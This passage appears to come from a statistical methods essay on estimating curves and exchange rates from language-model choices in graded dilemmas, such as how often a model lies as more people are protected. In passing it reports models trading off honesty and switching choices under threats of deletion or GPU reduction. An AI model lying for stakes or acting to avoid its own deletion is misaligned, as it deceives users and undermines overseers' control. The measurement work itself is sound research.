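Mikaelson and colleagues recognised this problem and added further criteria. Of their 23 combinations with significant slopes, they classed only five as adaptive or threshold-based trade-offs. However, one of the added measures, an effect size called Cohen's d, has its own flaw. They calculated it by dividing the difference between the average proportions at ranks 0 to 5 and ranks 6 to 10 by the variation between ranks. GPT-5's response to GPU reduction has a very large d of 3.18, although its choice probability varied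 by only 6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1's complete switch on deletion has a d of 0.58, because the switch came so early that ten of the 11 ranks look the same.

Classification accuracy is even less sensitive to the shape of the curve. It is the share of choices a curve predicts correctly when any probability of lying above 50 percent counts as predicting "lie" and any lower one as predicting "truth". A probability of 51 percent therefore counts the same as one of 99 percent, which discards the information that distinguishes one link from another. The linear and logarithmic fits to the lying data both predict truth at 10 and 100 people and lies at 1,000, so both are right in 78 of 120 runs, or 65 percent, compared with 62 percent for always predicting truth.

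Mazeika and colleagues measure the fit of their utility model by how accurately it predicts choices. High accuracy is good evidence that a language model ranks outcomes consistently, but weak evidence that the probit link or the fitted distances between outcomes are right. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found an average accuracy of 94 percent on held-out pairs and sensibly used it only as a sanity check before its main experiment. Researchers can test the curve itself by calculating the deviance on held-out choices, which penalises a confident wrong prediction more than a less confident one.

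In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues also drop a good from their exchange-rate analysis if its logarithmic curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. This is a reasonable way to avoid meaningless rates. But because the rule removes goods that do not follow a logarithm fairly closely, the close fits among the remaining goods are not evidence that utility is logarithmic in general, which would have to be tested with the dropped goods included.

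The cut-off is also easier to meet for some goods than for others, because it doesn't account for how much utility changes with quantity. If a good's utility hardly rises, almost any fitted curve passes. For example, the three cockroach utilities above are far from logarithmic, yet the best logarithmic curve through them has a mean squared error of only 0.014. A good whose utility rises steeply could fail even if it departs only modestly from a logarithmic curve.

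This is backwards for exchange rates, which are most sensitive to errors in utility when utility changes little with quantity. A mean squared error of 0.05 means a typical error of 0.22 units of utility. An error that large changes the exchange rate by a factor of 1.3 if utility rises by 0.8 per unit of ln N, and by a factor of 3 if it rises by 0.2. A better rule would convert the error into uncertainty about the exchange rate and drop goods for which that uncertainty is too large.

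### What token log-probabilities add

When a developer exposes token log-probabilities, researchers can calculate the log-odds of a single-token answer without sampling noise. They can then see directly whether the log-odds follow a straight line, instead of inferring it from counts of sampled answers.

In the lying data, the slight bend in the log-odds is well within sampling error. If the same three values came from log-probabilities, the bend would be a real feature of the model's response to that prompt. Testing 20 levels would then take only 20 calls per wording and would show whether the bend continues, as it would with a ceiling or a more compressed axis.

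Log-probabilities also help with perfect separation. Log-odds of −6 and −12 will both usually produce no lies in 50 runs, but the difference is visible in the log-probabilities, so a switch that looks vertical may turn out to be a steep line with a measurable slope. Researchers should also check how much probability goes to tokens other than A and B, since a growing share could mean that the model is about to refuse.

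The method does not reduce the variation between wordings. If wording accounts for 90 percent of the variance in choices, as Huang found for ratings, removing all the sampling noise would eliminate only about a tenth of the variance. A bend may appear with one wording and not with another, so the plot needs one line per wording. For models that reason before answering, the log-probability of the final token reflects only the reasoning in that run, so researchers have to go back to counting answers over many runs.

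## What can be reported when several curves fit equally well?

When several curves fit equally well, the safest result to report is the pair of neighbouring stakes levels between which the choice probability crosses 50 percent. This pair can be found without a link function or a stakes axis, but choosing a single number between the two levels requires an axis, even with methods psychologists call model-free.

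### Assuming only that the curve rises

Monotone (or isotonic) regression assumes only that the choice probability never falls as the stakes rise. If the observed rates rise from level to level, the fit returns them unchanged. When a rate is lower than the one before it, the fit gives both levels their combined rate, and it repeats this pooling until no rate falls. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, note that this gives the maximum likelihood estimate for a rising curve. In contingent valuation, economists get the same fit from the Turnbull estimator.

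Suppose researchers add a level of 300 people to the three-level lying data, and the model lies in 14 of 40 runs there.

| People protected | Lies in 40 runs | Observed rate | Monotone fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 16 | 40% | 37.5% |
| 300 | 14 | 35% | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 55% | 55% |

The observed lying rate is lower at 300 people than at 100, so the fit pools those two levels into 30 lies in 80 runs. The fitted rate is below 50 percent at 300 people and above 50 percent at 1,000, so the estimated crossing is between those levels. The true crossing could be elsewhere because of sampling error. At 1,000 people, the model lied in 22 of 40 runs, which gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of 40 to 69 percent, so the true rate there may be below 50 percent.

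To get a single number, researchers can draw a straight line between the fitted points. The line from 37.5 to 55 percent reaches 50 percent after 71 percent of the gap between the two levels, which is 800 people on a linear axis and 709 on a logarithmic one. Logistic fits to the same four levels give about 805 and 775, respectively. Interpolation therefore avoids the choice of link function, but its result still depends on the axis. Oron and Flournoy consider straight-line interpolation the safest option when there are few levels, but they call estimates between levels "rather speculative".

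Pooling can also leave no unique crossing. If the model had lied 21 times at 100 people and 19 times at 300, the pooled rate would be exactly 50 percent, and every number from 100 to 300 would qualify as the crossing. Oron and Flournoy replace the pooled levels with one point at their average stakes, which substantially reduced estimation error in their simulations when reversals occurred. But the average depends on the axis. In the table's example, it is 200 people on a linear axis and 173 on a logarithmic one, which moves the estimated crossing to 771 and 606 people, respectively.

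### Averaging the switching levels

The Spearman-Kärber method estimates the mean switching level instead of the 50 percent point. It treats each rise in the choice probability as the share of runs that switch within that gap, and places those runs at the gap's midpoint:

mean = Σ (p at the upper level − p at the lower level) × midpoint of the gap

Suppose a model lies in 0, 25, 75 and 100 percent of runs at 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 people. On a linear axis, the midpoints of the gaps between these levels are 30, 125 and 600, so the mean switching level is 0.25 × 30 + 0.5 × 125 + 0.25 × 600 = 220 people. On a logarithmic axis, the same calculation gives a geometric mean of 100. The method assumes no link function, but it assumes that switching levels are spread evenly within each gap, and what counts as even depends on the axis.

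The method also needs tested levels that cover the whole switch, from 0 to 100 percent of runs. In the four-level lying data, 45 percent of runs are still truthful at 1,000 people, so researchers have to guess where the last run would switch. On a linear axis starting at zero, a guess of 10,000 people gives a mean of about 2,600, and a guess of 100,000 gives about 22,800. On a logarithmic axis starting at one person, the same guesses give 261 and 438.

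### Fitting a line to nearby levels

Local linear fitting assumes that the curve is smooth but not that it has a particular shape. At each point on the stakes axis, it fits a straight line to the data, giving nearby levels more weight, and keeps only the line's value at that point. These values together form the curve. Żychaluk and Foster (2009), in *Model-free estimation of a psychometric function*, developed the method for perception experiments because researchers rarely know the correct curve, and fitting a wrong one can mislead them.

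The method still uses both a link and an axis. *Model-Free Estimation of a Psychometric Function*, the software manual by Marin-Franch, Zychaluk and Foster (2023), describes fitting lines on a transformed scale, by default the log-odds. The software also needs a bandwidth, measured in the units of the axis, that determines how quickly a level's weight falls with distance. With a bandwidth of 100 people, the levels at 10 and 100 would influence each other strongly but have almost no influence on the estimate at 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, the three levels would be equally spaced. As the bandwidth grows, the result approaches an ordinary fit with the chosen link.

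These choices matter little when the levels are closely spaced. In Żychaluk and Foster's worked example, a person reported in each of 104 trials whether they could see a flash of light, which was shown at ten intensities. The local linear fit estimated the 50 percent point at 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The person saw the flash on 3 of 11 trials at an intensity of 0.9 and on 4 of 5 at 1.1. Interpolating between those two levels gives 0.99 on a linear axis and 0.98 on a logarithmic one. A graded dilemma with three or four widely spaced levels has too little data for local fitting to add much.

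### Averaging the curves

Researchers can also keep every plausible curve and average the results, giving more weight to curves that fit better. A common weight is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between a curve's AIC and the lowest AIC in the set. These are the weights for the original three-level data:

| Curve | Weight | People needed for 50% | People needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
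| Log-log, log axis | 25% | 443 | 130 billion |
| Probit, log axis | 24% | 467 | 34 million |
| Logistic, log axis | 23% | 468 | 370 million |
| Complementary log-log, log axis | 22% | 500 | 670,000 |
| Logistic, linear axis | 6% | about 800 | 4,700 |
| Weighted average | | 487 | 33 billion |

The average for 50 percent is sensible, and it changes only from 487 to 502 people if the log-log curve is left out. The average for 99 percent is about four times the world's population, but it falls to about 130 million without the log-log curve. The weights reflect how well the curves fit between 10 and 1,000 people, where the four curves on the logarithmic axis nearly coincide, so they provide almost no evidence about which of those four is right at much higher stakes.

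A Bayesian analysis instead weights each curve by its posterior probability, which depends on how well the curve predicted the data, averaged over the parameter values considered plausible beforehand. BIC roughly approximates these weights, and here it gives the same weights as AIC.

The result also depends on whether we average the curves or the estimates from each curve. Averaging the five curves first, and then finding where the averaged curve reaches the target, gives about 500 people for 50 percent and about 700 million for 99 percent. The 50 percent figure is close to the direct average of the estimates, 487, but the 99 percent figure is nearly 50 times smaller than the direct average, 33 billion. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) warns that averaging the estimates directly may be more sensitive to extremes.

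Their guidance, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), recommends Bayesian model averaging for benchmark doses, with eight candidate curves for yes-or-no outcomes. It recommends choosing a target response within the observed range, which avoids the problem at 99 percent. It also advises toxicologists to consider alternatives when the upper end of the 90 percent interval is more than 50 times the lower end. This test is lenient, since even the 95 percent interval for the three-level logistic fit, 150 to 7,400 people, would just pass. More and colleagues acknowledge that such cut-offs have no basis in statistical theory.

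### Objections to averaging

Averaging the curves works only if at least one of them is close to the truth. All eight of EFSA's curves for yes-or-no outcomes approach 100 percent at very high doses. In *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026) say they left out curves with a lower ceiling because these are biologically implausible. Assuming that the response always approaches 100 percent is a poor choice for a language model, which may refuse to lie at any stakes.

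The Dutch public health institute RIVM objected to other parts of the guidance, according to minutes published by EFSA (2024). RIVM argued that toxicologists should compare doses as ratios, as on a logarithmic axis. For responses measured on a continuous scale, such as body weight, it objected that EFSA's average mixes curves that treat variation as multiplicative with curves that treat it as additive. It also found the instructions for setting priors unclear. EFSA replied that inappropriate curves get little weight from the data and that nobody knows the true distribution in advance, but the meeting ended without agreement.

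RIVM's objection has some force for graded dilemmas, because averaging curves on linear and logarithmic axes combines two incompatible accounts of how the model responds to stakes. EFSA's reply works only when the data can distinguish the curves, and even much larger datasets may not always show which axis fits better. *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination* fitted both axes to 45 curves from 26 people comparing durations. The logarithmic axis fitted most of them better, but for some the linear axis seemed better or the two looked similar. Researchers should therefore report the result for each axis alongside any average.

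Simulations by Aerts and colleagues favour Bayesian averaging over the older method of AIC weights and bootstrap intervals. In data modelled on a study of bisphenol A, 83 percent of the Bayesian estimates passed EFSA's factor-of-50 test, compared with 3 percent of the estimates from the older method. But the test measures only how narrow an interval is, so an estimate can pass even if its interval misses the true dose. Some of the narrowing comes from the priors, which are designed to steer the fit where the data are weak.

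### Where to test next

Runs at levels near the crossing make the estimate of the exchange rate more precise, while runs at levels far above it help to distinguish the links. In the four-level example, another 40 runs at about 550 people, the geometric mean of 300 and 1,000, would add little because the fitted lying rate rises by only 9 percentage points between those two levels.

Researchers need more runs to locate the indifference point when the slope is shallower. For a 95 percent interval that extends a factor of 1.25 either side of that point, they need about 3,200 independent runs near it at the fitted slope of 0.71 per tenfold increase, but about 100 at a slope of 4.

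Psychologists usually have to work with fewer trials. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing levels in simulations with only 60 to 120 trials. One adaptive method, used in *Integration of Semi-Circular Canal and Otolith Cues for Direction Discrimination*, refits the curve after every answer, simulates the next answer at each possible level, and picks the level that would change the fit most. That study assumed a cumulative normal curve throughout. The method is efficient if the assumption is right, but levels chosen to estimate one curve may be poor for testing it against another.

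Comparing link functions requires data at much higher stakes, such as the 100,000 people in the hold-out example, and many more runs at the lower levels.

Language models make it practical to test both more wordings and more levels. Huang's study of moral dilemmas used more than 400 times the 3,200 runs needed here. Researchers should spread the extra runs over more levels as well as adding wordings. For animal studies, More and colleagues similarly recommend using more dose levels with the same total number of animals.

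### What to report

More and colleagues ask toxicologists to report enough detail for others to follow the analysis, including the raw counts at each dose, the candidate curves and the software version. An equivalent report for the three-level lying data would look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | 8, 16 and 22 lies in 40 runs each, with no refusals |
| Tested range | 10 to 1,000 people |
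| Main fit | Logistic link, logarithmic axis |
| Floor and ceiling | Fixed at 0 and 1 |
| Levels on either side of the crossing | 100 and 1,000 people |
| Exchange rate from the main fit | 470 people (95 percent interval 150 to 7,400) |
| Exchange rate from other plausible curves | 440 to 500 with other links on the logarithmic axis; about 800 with a logistic link on the linear axis |

The raw counts matter most because anyone can use them to refit the data with another link or axis. Researchers should list them for each wording and option order, count refusals separately, and state the temperature. The rounding follows More and colleagues, who recommend two significant figures.

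If the lying rate never crosses 50 percent, researchers should report a bound. For example, if the study had stopped at 100 people, the result would have been "more than 100 people" instead of 259. With 16 lies in 40 runs, even that bound is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the lying rate at 100 people runs from 26 to 55 percent. With 40 lies in 100 runs, the upper limit would fall just below 50 percent, and the bound would be well supported.
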